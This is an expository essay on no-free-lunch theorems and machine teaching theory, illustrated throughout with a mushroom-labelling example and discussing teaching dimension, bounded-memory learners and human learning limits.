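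The last step is to show that the error is large reasonably often. If it exceeded 1/8 with probability p below 1/7, the average error would be at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is less than 1/4. So if the average error is at least 1/4, the error must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out every step of the argument for a proof checker.

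The guarantee gets worse as the number of unseen cases grows. If there are at least k times as many cases as examples, the average error on the worst target is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With 300 examples and the 1,024 kinds of mushroom that ten features allow, the average error is at least a third. With thirty features, the lower bound is almost 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

Sutherland (2024) points out in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* that which target is hard depends on the learner and on m, the number of training examples. So there need not be a single target on which a learner fails however large m gets. Sutherland also proves the theorem for any class of rules that shatters 2m cases, which connects it to VC theory's lower bounds on sample size.

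### Whether the world is a uniform draw

The usual reply to Wolpert's theorem is that our world is not a random pick from all possible worlds. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, describes a function whose values someone set by secretly rolling a die for each one. Knowing one value doesn't help predict the next, so no prediction method beats another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote earlier critics who called the uniform average over all possible worlds the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible.

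Such a universe has almost no short rules. A full list of labels for the 1,024 kinds takes 1,024 binary digits, and at most one list in about 17 million can be described in 1,000. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an exact condition for the related problem of searching for the best option. All search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely targets exactly when every reshuffling of each target is also in the set. Under this condition, if "poisonous if it has a ring" is a possible target for our eight kinds, then so are the 69 other ways of making four of the eight poisonous. Igel and Toussaint report that practical problems are unlikely to have this property.

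A learner can collect evidence against the uniform world. Suppose the beginner with the 59,049 rules has seen 300 different kinds, and one of the rules fits them all. If each label had been decided by a coin toss, as in the uniform world, the chance of this would be below one in 10⁸⁵. A beginner who had given a world with simple rules even a one-in-a-trillion chance should now reject the uniform world.

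But this doesn't settle the labels of the other 724 kinds. The evidence would be the same if the rule held for exactly those 300 kinds and failed for all the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up the philosopher Nelson Goodman's general point that any record of the past contains many patterns, and that these continue in incompatible ways.

Wolpert's position is close to this. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing learners but doesn't advocate it. How well a learner does depends on how well its assumptions match the world, and someone who knows only that the world is not uniform doesn't know which learner matches it. If one learner beats another under some distributions of targets, it must do worse under the rest. He therefore thinks anyone who recommends a method should argue that the world suits it.

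Sterkenburg and Grünwald make this same demand of Wolpert. His claim that all learners are equivalent needs a uniform weighting of possible worlds, and they argue that he has given no good reason for that weighting, or for believing that any objective distribution over worlds exists. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weighting, which is that every fixed method of drawing conclusions from data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Keeping this claim seems right, because it is enough to show that every learner has a bias, and it leaves open that some biases suit our world far better than others.

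### Justification relative to assumptions

If every learner needs a bias that the data cannot supply, it may seem that nobody has grounds for preferring one method to another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this mistakes what a method is. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and the user's assumptions go into the class. One such method picks whichever rule in the class H makes the fewest errors on the n examples. Its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

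$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{2n}}$$

whatever the true labels are. For the beginner's 59,049 rules and 300 examples this comes to 13.5 percentage points. A perverse method that picks the rule with the *most* errors ends up equally close to the worst rule in the class. So there is a good reason to prefer the sensible method, given the class.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the class contains a good rule. If the odd-number rule is the true one, the method will work as guaranteed and still give the beginner a rule hardly better than a coin toss. A larger class is more likely to contain a good rule but needs more examples. In practice, people choose a class using what they already know. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe someone learning to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness. This person knows nothing about papayas but has eaten other fruit, and so guesses that the good ones fall within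 some range of colour and some range of softness.

That guess rests on earlier learning, which had its own assumptions, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that they have not solved David Hume's problem of why the past should be a guide to the future, and argue only that the theorems don't make it worse.

Appealing to simplicity does not remove the need for prior assumptions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a preference for simple rules in the same relative way and finds no absolute justification for it. One difficulty is that the mathematics measures how varied a set of rules is, not how simple any one rule is. Sutherland illustrates this by taking a class of rules, choosing any set of cases, and reversing every rule's verdict on those cases. The new rules may look bizarre, but the class has the same VC dimension as before. The learner therefore has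 to supply the standard for which rules count as simple, and learners differ in the standards they use.

### A teacher and a learner with different biases

In both theorems the learner gets labels for some of the cases and no other help. People can still be taught, because a teacher can supply the missing information directly. In the example with five mushrooms seen, a teacher who says "anything with a ring is poisonous" picks out one rule from eight. That gives the beginner as much information as three yes-or-no answers, enough to get the last three kinds right. One sentence is enough here because the rule is short in words that both people understand. If someone had tossed coins to label the 1,024 kinds, a beginner who had seen 300 would need the other 724 labels one by one, and so would a machine.

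It is riskier to teach by examples alone, because the teacher has to guess which rules the learner will find natural. Suppose again that a ring means poison. The teacher assumes that the learner is wondering which single feature is the dangerous one, and shows two mushrooms:

- one with a ring and nothing else, which is poisonous
- one with white gills and scales but no ring, which is edible

Only the ring can be the dangerous feature, so the teacher stops. But this learner finds it simpler to think of mushrooms as plain or ornate, and concludes that those with at most one feature are poisonous and the rest are safe, which also fits both examples. The learner now wrongly thinks that the mushroom with no features, the one with only white gills and the one with only scales are poisonous. The learner also wrongly thinks that the three kinds that combine a ring with something else are safe. That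 makes all six of the kinds the teacher didn't show wrong, whereas flipping a coin would have got about three of them right.

Showing the learner any one of the six with its label would have exposed the misunderstanding. The teacher had no reason to do so, because the lesson was complete for the learner they had in mind. A person and a machine that study the same two mushrooms without a teacher can also reach different rules, one based on rings and the other on plainness, because the examples don't favour either.

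It isn't clear that the theorems apply to people. Sterkenburg and Grünwald limit them to procedures that fully determine which conclusion follows from which data, and suggest that everyday human reasoning may not be such a procedure. Wolpert treats his two scientists as learning algorithms. Whether the theorems apply to people hardly matters for the mushroom lesson, which requires only a learner who prefers plainness to rings. The theorems do not show how often real people and machines diverge like this.

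### Arguments that the theorems do not support

Many researchers cite Wolpert for the claim that no single model can be the best at everything. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, argues that his result instead shows that learning from data requires assumptions. Averaged over all conceivable targets, every learner performs equally well, whether specialist or generalist. One learner could still beat another on every target that actually comes up without violating the theorem.

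Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, use the theorem against artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that any definition of AGI that covers everything computable is infeasible, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. One definition they reject on such grounds, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, covers all computable environments but gives simple ones far more weight than complicated ones, so Wolpert's uniform average does not apply to it.

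The argument about energy is separate, and it only works if the tasks have little in common. Someone who learns to read does so once and then uses the skill in law, medicine and cookery. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when they share structure, and cite evidence that it can also hurt. They may well be right that a system built only to fold proteins will beat one that also folds laundry, but experiments would have to establish that for those two tasks.

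Most people who want to build AGI are aiming for less than "everything computable". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but says LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. AISafety.info, an introductory website, makes the related point that an AGI only has to work in our universe. The online explainer with the die adds that the theorems don't rule out a research system made of human-like minds, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person and able to copy itself at will.

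A more recent argument relies on computing time. Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) proved that a certain learning problem is infeasible under a standard assumption, and concluded that nobody will build a human-like mind in the next few decades. Sutherland replies that the proof only shows that every fast learning method fails on *some* targets. A system that answers every question with "banana please" is easy to learn, for example. The proof doesn't settle whether human-like behaviour is one of the hard targets or one of the easy ones. (A complexity result about AI alignment also goes by the name "no free lunch", but it is a different theorem.)

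In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun also calls human generality an illusion, arguing that people are general only across the problems they can imagine. He adds that there are "lots of mathematical arguments for this". Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

With a hundred yes-or-no features, people can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of labels, and the same is true of machines, because a complete list takes about 10³⁰ bits, more than any computer can store. For anyone who sees fewer than half the cases, the textbook no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that there is a target on which they have at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate above 1/8. But the labels in that target may be random, in which case there was no insight to miss. Such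 a target exists for every machine too, and the theorem doesn't imply that machines do well where people do badly.

Chess, which LeCun and his co-authors offer as proof that humans are not general, is a poor illustration of the theorems. The rules determine the best moves in every position, and people miss them because, as LeCun says, they lack the speed and memory to search the possibilities. That is a limit on computing power, which neither theorem deals with.

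The theorems also don't prevent people from noticing their own failures. To test a rule, a person only needs to try it on new cases and learn the answers. Someone whose rule is wrong half the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all twenty of twenty new mushrooms right.

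## What a good teacher can change

A learner gains little from most mushrooms found at random. A teacher who knows the rule can skip those and show only the informative ones. This can eliminate anywhere from none to nearly all of the examples the learner would otherwise need, depending on which rules the learner considers plausible and how well the teacher knows the learner.

### Counting well-chosen examples

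Suppose again that the rule is "poisonous if the cap is wider than t centimetres", and that the learner wants to locate t to within a thousandth of the range of widths. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways to do this. A learner who sees random mushrooms knows only that t lies between the widest edible cap and the narrowest poisonous one seen so far, and needs about 1,000 mushrooms to make that gap small enough. A learner who can ask about any width needs about ten answers, because each one can halve the gap. A teacher needs two examples, an edible mushroom just below t and a poisonous one just above it. Two examples are still enough for greater precision if their caps are closer in width.

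Asking questions can't match this, because the learner doesn't know the answers in advance. If a share m of the remaining possibilities goes with the answer "poisonous", the learner can expect to gain

$$H(m) = -m\log_2 m-(1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

bits of information. As *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out, this is never more than one, and a teacher who knows the target is free of the limit. With 1,024 equally likely thresholds, the teacher's two examples convey ten bits.

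Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this kind of counting into a general measure. A teaching set for a rule c is a set of labelled cases that fits c and no other rule in the class C. The **teaching dimension** of the class is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule needs the most examples:

$$\text{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{T\text{ teaches }c}|T|$$

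Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, reached the same idea independently and called such a set a "key". The set must work for every learner who picks a rule that fits the examples, whatever that learner's preferences. This requirement also prevents the teacher and learner from cheating by numbering the rules beforehand and agreeing that the seventeenth mushroom on some list stands for rule seventeen.

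Suppose the teacher wants the beginner with the 59,049 rules to learn "poisonous if it has a ring and white gills". Four mushrooms are enough:

- one with all ten features, which is poisonous
- one with only a ring and white gills, which is poisonous
- one with only a ring, which is edible
- one with only white gills, which is edible

The two poisonous mushrooms have nothing in common except the ring and the gills, so no other feature can matter. The edible ones show that neither feature is enough by itself. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* credits Goldman and Kearns with the general formula: if r of the n features matter, the teacher needs min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. Four mushrooms are therefore still enough when there are thirty features. For that case, the finite-class formula gave 3,596 random examples, which guaranteed only a low error rate, whereas the teacher's four determine the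 rule exactly.

### One rule that spoils a class

Now suppose the learner thinks that at most one kind of mushroom is poisonous. The class contains a rule for each of the 2ⁿ kinds, "only this kind is poisonous", and one more rule, "no kind is poisonous". If one kind is poisonous, the teacher only has to show that one. If none is, the teacher has to show all 2ⁿ kinds, which is more than a billion with thirty features, because any kind left out could still be the poisonous one.

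This class has VC dimension 1, so it is about as easy to learn approximately from random examples as a class can be. A learner who wrongly suspects one kind in a billion will hardly ever make a mistake, at least if the kinds are equally common. The learner needs the billion examples only to be certain that there are no exceptions. Someone who wants to be sure from test runs alone that a program never crashes is in much the same position.

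Goldman and Kearns proved that when the teaching dimension is one less than the number of rules, as it is here, a single rule is responsible, and removing it lowers the teaching dimension to 1. The beginner's class is nearly as sensitive to a single rule. Its teaching dimension is 11, but adding the rule "no mushroom is poisonous" raises it to 1,024.

These numbers are for a learner who draws no conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples, but people usually do draw them. A learner who trusts the teacher to be helpful and is first shown an edible mushroom can conclude that nothing is poisonous, because a helpful teacher would have shown a poisonous one if there were any. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) builds a theory on this sort of inference. In its model, two examples are enough for any rule like the beginner's, however many features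 there are. For the ring-and-gills rule, the two poisonous mushrooms would do, since a helpful teacher would not have kept a feature the same in both unless it mattered. Teacher and learner need no secret code for this, but the learner must be right about the teacher. If the teacher has never come across the poisonous kind, the learner will wrongly conclude that every mushroom is safe to eat.

### A tutor for a learner with limited memory

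A teaching set has to work for every learner who fits the data, including very perverse ones, while a private tutor has only one learner. Juba and Williams (2013), in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, asked how long the tutor's lesson has to be if the learner has limited memory.

The learner sees one example at a time and stores everything it has learned in at most s bits of memory. It uses this memory to predict the next label, then sees the true label and updates the memory. The learner is *consistent* on a class of rules if, for any rule in the class, it always labels the examples it has already seen correctly. The theorem covers every class of rules about n-bit cases, every rule h in the class and every learner that is consistent on the class with s bits of memory. For each combination, there is a sequence of O(n·s) examples, meaning at most a fixed multiple of n times s,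 after which the learner always labels every case as h does.

The proof depends on a slightly odd notion of knowledge. A memory state *knows* a case if the learner could have reached that state through some sequence of examples of h that included the case. A consistent learner correctly labels every case its state knows, even one it hasn't seen, because its labels depend only on its state and so must be the same as if it had seen the case. As the learner sees more examples of h, its later states still know every case that its earlier states knew.

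1. Let U be the set of cases that the current state does not know. Pick s cases at random from U and teach them.
2. Call a state poor if it knows less than a quarter of U. The learner can end up in a particular poor state only if all s cases came from the part of U that this state knows. The chance of this is below (1/4)ˢ, or 2⁻²ˢ.
3. There are at most 2ˢ states, so the chance of ending up in any poor state is below 2⁻ˢ.
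4. This is less than 1, so at least one choice of s cases takes the learner to a state that knows a quarter of U or more. The tutor teaches those cases.
5. Each such round leaves at most three quarters of the unknown cases unknown. After k rounds at most (3/4)ᵏ2ⁿ remain, which is less than one case once k exceeds n/log₂(4/3), or about 2.4n. The whole lesson takes about 2.4·n·s examples.

The argument shows that a good lesson exists but not how to find it. To use the argument's method, the tutor would need a map of all the learner's memory states.

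Tailoring a lesson to a learner who uses the striking-out method can make it much shorter. With ten features, this learner has 59,050 possible states (the beginner's rules and the impossible one it starts from), which fit into 16 bits, so the proof guarantees a lesson of at most 400 examples. The two poisonous mushrooms from the four-example lesson are enough. The edible ones teach this learner nothing, because it drops a condition only when an example forces it to.

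Juba and Williams sum up their result as "there are no slow learners, only bad teachers", which is too generous for people. The number of examples their theorem guarantees will be enough grows with the learner's memory, because a learner with more states has more ways to misread a lesson. With thirty features, a memory of about 14.7 million bits (under two megabytes) already raises that number above the total number of kinds, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than showing them all.

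The theorem also applies only to rules that the learner can learn. An algorithm counts as a learner for h if at least one sequence of examples, of any length, brings it to label every case correctly and keep doing so. A consistent learner always meets this condition, because seeing all 2ⁿ cases would be enough. The beginner who considers only rules like "ring and white gills" does not meet it for the odd-number rule, because none of the beginner's states represents that rule, so no sequence of examples will help.

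Juba and Williams acknowledge that many learning algorithms are not consistent, because the algorithms get a case right and later switch to a rule that gets it wrong. Assuming consistency can also hide how hard a problem is. Juba and Williams prove that random examples bring any consistent learner close to the right rule after a limited number of mistakes. So an efficient learner with modest memory that stayed consistent on a cipher's decryption rules would learn to decrypt from random pairs of messages. If the cipher is secure, no such learner exists for the tutoring theorem to apply to.

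A teacher who must use the same sequence for everyone is much worse off. Juba and Williams took their inspiration from Hans Freudenthal, who in 1960 designed a radio message to teach mathematics to any intelligent being that received it. Suppose again that no mushroom is poisonous, and that for each kind there is one learner who suspects only that kind. A tutor can correct any one of these learners with a single example. A broadcast has to correct all of them, so it needs an example of every kind, 2ⁿ in all, even though the learners are very simple.

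But none of those learners makes more than two mistakes, which suggests counting mistakes instead of examples. Given a stream of uniformly random cases, any consistent learner with s bits of memory ends up with exactly the right rule, and with probability 1 − δ it makes at most O(s(n + log(1/δ))) mistakes. The stream still has to be exponentially long in some cases. The bound also has to depend on memory, because Juba and Williams construct a learner that makes at least s − 1 mistakes on every possible sequence. A textbook is likewise a broadcast to many learners, and readers who already get most of its exercises right can work through many pages before reaching one that corrects them.

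### Building a hard rule from easy pieces

A set of examples can be enough to determine a rule even when finding that rule isn't feasible. The eavesdropper is an extreme case, since the published number N determines the decryption rule but she can't find it. Shinohara and Miyano give a less extreme case, with rules of the form "poisonous if it has at least k of the features on this list". When there are thirty features, a teacher can quickly choose, for any such rule, at most sixty examples that rule out all the others. Yet under a standard assumption, no efficient method learns these rules from random examples if the learner must write the answer in that form.

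Human teachers deal with this by teaching the material in parts. *Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019) formally models this practice. The examples come from nature at random, and the teacher can only hold some back, not invent, relabel or reorder them. Each round teaches one piece of the rule, and once the learner has picked it up, that piece becomes a new feature to use in later rounds.

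Suppose a mushroom is poisonous if it has a ring or scales, but not both. The learner can consider only rules that join two features, or their absences, with "and" or "or". No such rule fits, however many mushrooms the learner sees. The teacher splits the rule into two pieces, "ring and no scales" and "scales and no ring". In each of the first two rounds the teacher shows only the mushrooms whose final label matches the value of the piece. (If the mismatches are more numerous, the teacher uses those instead.)

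| Mushroom | Label | Ring and no scales | Scales and no ring | Rounds in which the learner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | edible | no | no | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ring only | poisonous | yes | no | 1, 3 |
| Scales only | poisonous | no | yes | 2, 3 |
| Both | edible | no | no | 1, 2, 3 |

In round 1 the only poisonous mushrooms are those with a ring and no scales, and the learner finds that rule. In round 2 the learner finds the rule "scales and no ring" in the same way. Round 3 includes all the mushrooms. The learner can now use the two earlier rules as extra features, and the rule "either the first or the second" fits.

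Trimbach and Littman prove that this works for logical formulas of modest size, for a type of finite automaton and for shallow circuits. Kearns and Valiant had shown that these classes are infeasible to learn from examples if certain ciphers are secure. The two results are compatible because the teacher knows how the rule is built and chooses examples that reveal it. Trimbach and Littman note that the teacher could just as well provide all the examples at once, each with a list of the rounds it belongs to. The cipher's owner could in principle teach decryption this way, but the eavesdropper can't use the method because she doesn't have the lists.

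However, the error of the finished rule can be as large as the sum of the errors of its pieces, so a learner who wants at most 10 percent error on a rule with twenty pieces should get each piece wrong at most 0.5 percent of the time. The number of examples that the proof requires for each piece grows with the square of the number of pieces.

In an experiment, Trimbach and Littman taught a program an odd-number rule in which four of ten features mattered. The program reached perfect accuracy with about 100 examples, while seven standard learning programs that saw all the examples at once were still within ten percentage points of guessing. This comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because the odd-number rule is not among the provably hard classes, and a learner who knew to look for one could find it by solving equations from about twenty examples. Trimbach and Littman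 also suggest that good teachers are an important reason people can learn such complex things. This is plausible, but they taught only programs, not people.

To teach like this, a system needs a version of the rule made of parts the learner can understand. Even a network that labels every mushroom correctly may not contain such a version.

### A teacher who does not know the learner

The teacher whose two mushrooms misled the plain-or-ornate learner had wrongly guessed which rules that learner found natural. In *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019), Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues worked out how much worse a teacher does without knowing which rules the learner has in mind.

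A teacher who has to choose all the examples in advance can end up having to show every one. Suppose each mushroom comes with three measurements, cap width, stem length and weight, each recorded as a distance above or below average. There are three poisonous mushrooms, (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and three edible ones with the same numbers below average. The learner looks at only one measurement and has to learn where the line between edible and poisonous falls. If the teacher knows which measurement it is, the two mushrooms one unit above and one unit below average on it are enough. But each measurement has a different pair of borderline mushrooms. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), a learner who goes by stem length may put the line at 1.5 and call that mushroom edible. A teacher who doesn't know the measurement must therefore show all six mushrooms, and with k measurements the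 same construction requires all 2k.

Things improve if the teacher can quiz the learner between examples. The method that Dasgupta and colleagues propose starts by giving each of the m possible cases a small weight, 1/m. The teacher then repeats three steps:

1. Ask the learner to label every case, and note the mistakes. If there are none, stop.
2. Double the weights of the mislabelled cases until together they reach at least 1.
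3. Show the learner the true label of any case whose weight has passed a cut-off, which the teacher drew at random for that case at the start.

Say that t examples would have been enough for a teacher who knew the learner. Every wrong rule must mislabel at least one of those t cases, since otherwise it would fit them all. So every doubling doubles the weight of at least one of them. No weight ever goes above 2, which leaves room for at most t·log₂(2m) doublings. From this it follows that the expected number of examples is at most

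$$\bigl(1+t\log_2(2m)\bigr)\,\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

where |H| is the number of rules the learner might hold and δ is the chance that the method fails to finish on schedule. For the ring-and-gills rule with thirty features, t is 4, and with δ at 5 percent the formula gives about 4,500 examples. A teacher who chose everything in advance might need all billion.

The quiz helps because a learner's mistakes show which misunderstandings they have, so the teacher can address only those. Without it, the teacher has to guard against every misunderstanding a learner might have.

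Quizzing the learner reduces the number of examples needed, but it can require many questions. Each quiz covers every case, so with thirty features the learner would have to answer a billion questions per round. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this is sometimes unavoidable, because the learner may be wrong about only one case and the teacher can't know which. They conclude that the method suits machines better than people. A teacher who can accept a small error can quiz the learner on a random sample of cases instead, which is closer to what schools do.

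The method works well with machine learners. From an artificial set of 4,000 points in two crescent shapes, it picked 19 examples in five batches. A standard classifier trained on those 19 came within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached when trained on all 4,000. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the method needed 4,445 examples.

### What the theorems ask of the teacher

In all these results, the teacher knows the right answer, can find out how the learner thinks, can find a good lesson and wants the learner to succeed. Current AI systems meet some of these conditions better than others.

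In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm what a model asserts, as happened with the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mint reported. On most other subjects, a language model may produce an answer whether or not it has good grounds for one, and short lessons are very sensitive to wrong answers. Flipping any one label in the four mushrooms that teach the ring-and-gills rule produces a coherent lesson for a different rule, so the learner sees no contradiction that would reveal the error. If the teacher mislabels 5 percent of cases, independently of one another, about 19 percent of such lessons contain at least one error. Someone who learns from hundreds of random examples has a better chance of noticing that something doesn't fit, because those examples include the redundancy that a good teacher leaves out to keep the lesson short.

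A small numerical example shows how much a teacher's success depends on knowing the learner. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner who estimates the ratio of y to x and cautiously shrinks the estimate towards zero. From one example (x, y), the learner computes xy/(x² + λ), where a larger λ means more caution. The true ratio is 1. A teacher who believes that λ is 1 shows the pair (1, 2). If the teacher is right, the learner gets 2/2 = 1, but if λ is really 2, the learner gets 2/3. Even when the lesson works, the example is false, because the correct y for x = 1 is 1. Zhu and colleagues remark that this sort of lying may raise ethical questions in education.

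A teacher who knows how a learner draws conclusions can also teach it better by showing it only some of the data, without falsifying any. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, consider a learner who puts the dividing line halfway between the closest edible and poisonous examples. Suppose the edible caps are 9, 5 and 1 millimetres below the true line and the poisonous ones are 3, 5.2 and 8 millimetres above it. The learner puts the line 1 millimetre too high if it sees all six, but only 0.1 millimetres too high if it sees just the caps at 5 below and 5.2 above. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n when the learner sees n random examples, and to 1/n² when the teacher picks the best pair from among them.

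AI systems have this kind of knowledge about people only in narrow areas. Zhu and colleagues mention flashcard programs that estimate how fast a user forgets vocabulary and schedule reviews accordingly. A chatbot can at least quiz its user, which is the kind of interaction that Dasgupta and colleagues found so useful. But the theorems with exact numbers all start from the set of rules a learner can consider, and nobody can write down that set for a person. The theorems also assume that learners apply their rules correctly. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) instead studies learners who may make mistakes, such as taking 27 for a prime.

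Finding the lesson is the condition that favours machines most. Shinohara and Miyano proved that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-complete, so probably no fast method always succeeds. But repeatedly showing whichever case eliminates the most remaining wrong rules works reasonably well. The resulting set is larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rules. A computer can do this in moments for the beginner's 59,049 rules and 1,024 kinds, although someone again has to supply the list of rules first.

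The last condition concerns the system's purpose. AlphaZero learned to win chess games and was not rewarded for making its moves instructive. An assistant that answers on request suits a user who wants to rely on it, but a tutor often teaches better by withholding the answer and asking another question. Whether a product does this depends on what its developer trained it to do.

The same mathematics applies to a teacher with bad intentions. Zhu and colleagues count data poisoning as a form of teaching, in which an attacker chooses training examples so that, for instance, a spam filter learns to let certain messages through. Such a teacher may not need to lie. The two mushrooms that led the plain-or-ornate learner to get everything else wrong both had correct labels. That teacher had honestly misjudged the learner, but someone who knew how the learner thought could have chosen the same mushrooms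 on purpose, and the learner could not have told the difference from the examples alone.

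## Where human learners break the assumptions of the theory

The learner in the theorems applies every rule without error and chooses from a fixed list of rules, either alone or with one teacher. Psychologists have measured several ways in which people differ from this learner. Some of these differences make people weaker learners and others make them stronger, so a figure like 69,600 examples could be too low or too high for a real person.

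### Misapplying a rule

Someone who knows that mushrooms with a ring and white gills are poisonous may still mistake white gills for cream. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernández-Orallo bring slips like this into the theory in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*. They write c(x) for what a rule c really implies about a case x, and ĉ(x) for what the learner L concludes, which can vary from one occasion to the next. The learner's **deductive error** is the chance that the two differ:

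$$\gamma_L(c,x)=\Pr[\hat{c}(x)\neq c(x)]$$

It depends on both the rule and the case. It is harder to tell whether 8,250,715,087,503 is prime than whether it is even.

Suppose a teacher wants to convey the rule "ends in 7" to a learner who is also considering "is prime". The teacher could show 27 and say that it fits, or show 13 and say that it doesn't. A perfect learner would drop "is prime" after seeing either example, so the ordinary theory of teaching sets treats the two as equally good. But a human learner might misjudge whether the number is prime and keep the wrong rule. If the probability of this error, γ, is 0.1 for 27 and 0.01 for 13, which almost everyone recognizes as prime, the teacher would do better to show 13.

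Slips do the most damage to a learner who works by elimination, because a single mistake can permanently eliminate the true rule. If this learner misjudges one case in a hundred, the true rule has a 5 percent chance of remaining after 300 examples. Telle and colleagues propose a "prudent" learner, who counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and picks the rule with the highest count. In their small illustration with two rules and two examples, the learner misjudges one example 10 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. With the easier example alone, both kinds of learner find the true rule with probability 0.81. Adding the harder example raises the prudent learner's probability to 0.89 but lowers the eliminating learner's to 0.71, because the eliminating learner has another chance to reject the true rule.

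People who make mistakes applying a correct rule can do better with a slightly wrong one that is easier to apply. Suppose someone misapplies the true rule in 10 percent of cases but never misapplies a simpler rule that gives the same answer in 95 percent of cases. Switching to the simpler rule cuts their error rate from 10 percent to 5 percent. An expert who could recite a machine's exact rule might therefore still want a rule of thumb for daily use.

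Telle and colleagues ran their experiment on a language model, not people. They used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to the minimum, because stronger models made almost no errors on the task. The five rules were "multiple of 5", "multiple of 7" and so on for 11, 13 and 17. To measure γ, they asked the model about each rule and each number up to 1,000, 20 times each, for 100,000 questions in all. For the lessons, they used single numbers divisible by only one of the five, and asked the model 100 times which one it was.

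Numbers with a low average deductive error (γ) made good lessons. The model gave wrong answers less than 10 percent of the time on them, and often gave none. A teacher who ignored γ could have picked numbers on which the model failed more than half the time, or every time. A simple program that looked for numbers likely to rule out every rival hypothesis chose 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34, and the model got at least 98 percent right on each. Lessons that needed two numbers, one that fits and one that doesn't, went much worse. The model got between 39 and 100 percent of answers wrong even with the pairs the program chose, and γ predicted the failures less well.

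This is modest support for the theory. The prompt listed the five divisors and asked which one fit, so the model "learned" largely by repeating the checks on which the researchers had already measured its errors. A teacher also can't ask a person 100,000 questions.

People do make the kind of mistake that the model of deductive error assumes, though. In *Human Rademacher Complexity*, Zhu, Rogers and Gibson gave students three minutes to study 40 computer-drawn shapes, ranging from spiky to smooth and each labelled A or B. In one task, shapes in the middle of the range had one label and those at both ends had the other. All five students who did this task then mislabelled between 3 and 32 percent of the shapes they had just studied. Forgetting may explain some of these mistakes, but a consistent learner would have labelled every studied shape correctly.

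People also can't tell very similar cases apart, which spoils the two-example lesson for the cap-width rule, because its precision depends on showing two nearly identical caps. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, adds a cost for examples that are hard to distinguish. If the caps differ by ε, the teacher has to minimise

$$\ln\varepsilon+\frac{c}{\varepsilon}$$

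where c reflects how poor the learner's eyesight is. The first term rewards precision and the second penalises closeness. The minimum is at ε = c, so the teacher should stop there and accept the remaining uncertainty about the threshold.

These slips make people weaker than the theory's learner and make the teacher's planning harder. Telle and colleagues find the shortest reliable lesson by trying every subset of the m available examples, which takes time proportional to at least 2ᵐ. Their proof that no method could be much faster assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 refuted that hypothesis, so this lower bound is no longer established. Their hardness result for lessons of limited length assumes that the W-hierarchy, a ranking of hard problems, does not collapse. That assumption is unproved, but OpenAI's algorithm does not refute it.

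### Memory and time

The theory's bounded learner has s bits of memory, but nobody knows the value of s for a person. Psychologists have measured something narrower, working memory, which is what a person can hold in mind and use at one time. George Miller estimated it at about seven items in 1956. Nelson Cowan later argued for about four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

Filling even a little of working memory interferes with reasoning. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes an experiment in which people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer while remembering a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid. Accuracy was 16 percent with an easy pattern and 3 percent with a hard one. The hard pattern had four dots, which can be arranged in nine squares in 126 ways, so it held about seven bits. The beginner who strikes out conditions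 for ten mushroom features has to keep track of about 16 bits.

People's memory over a few minutes is also poor. In Zhu, Rogers and Gibson's experiments, students studied their sheets, did ten sums in their heads, and then labelled the same items from memory. Even those with only five items to remember made mistakes.

Written records remove most of this limit. If the students had kept their printed sheets, they could have consulted all the labels. A person may not notice a pattern spread across hundreds of pages of notes, but a computer can search for one. If the computer also applies the pattern to each new case, the person is relying on the computer and hasn't learned anything.

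Years of study change what a person remembers as one item. In experiments that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, a chess master looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then put about sixteen pieces back correctly, while a beginner managed about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The master remembered familiar groups of pieces, so the gain was specific to chess.

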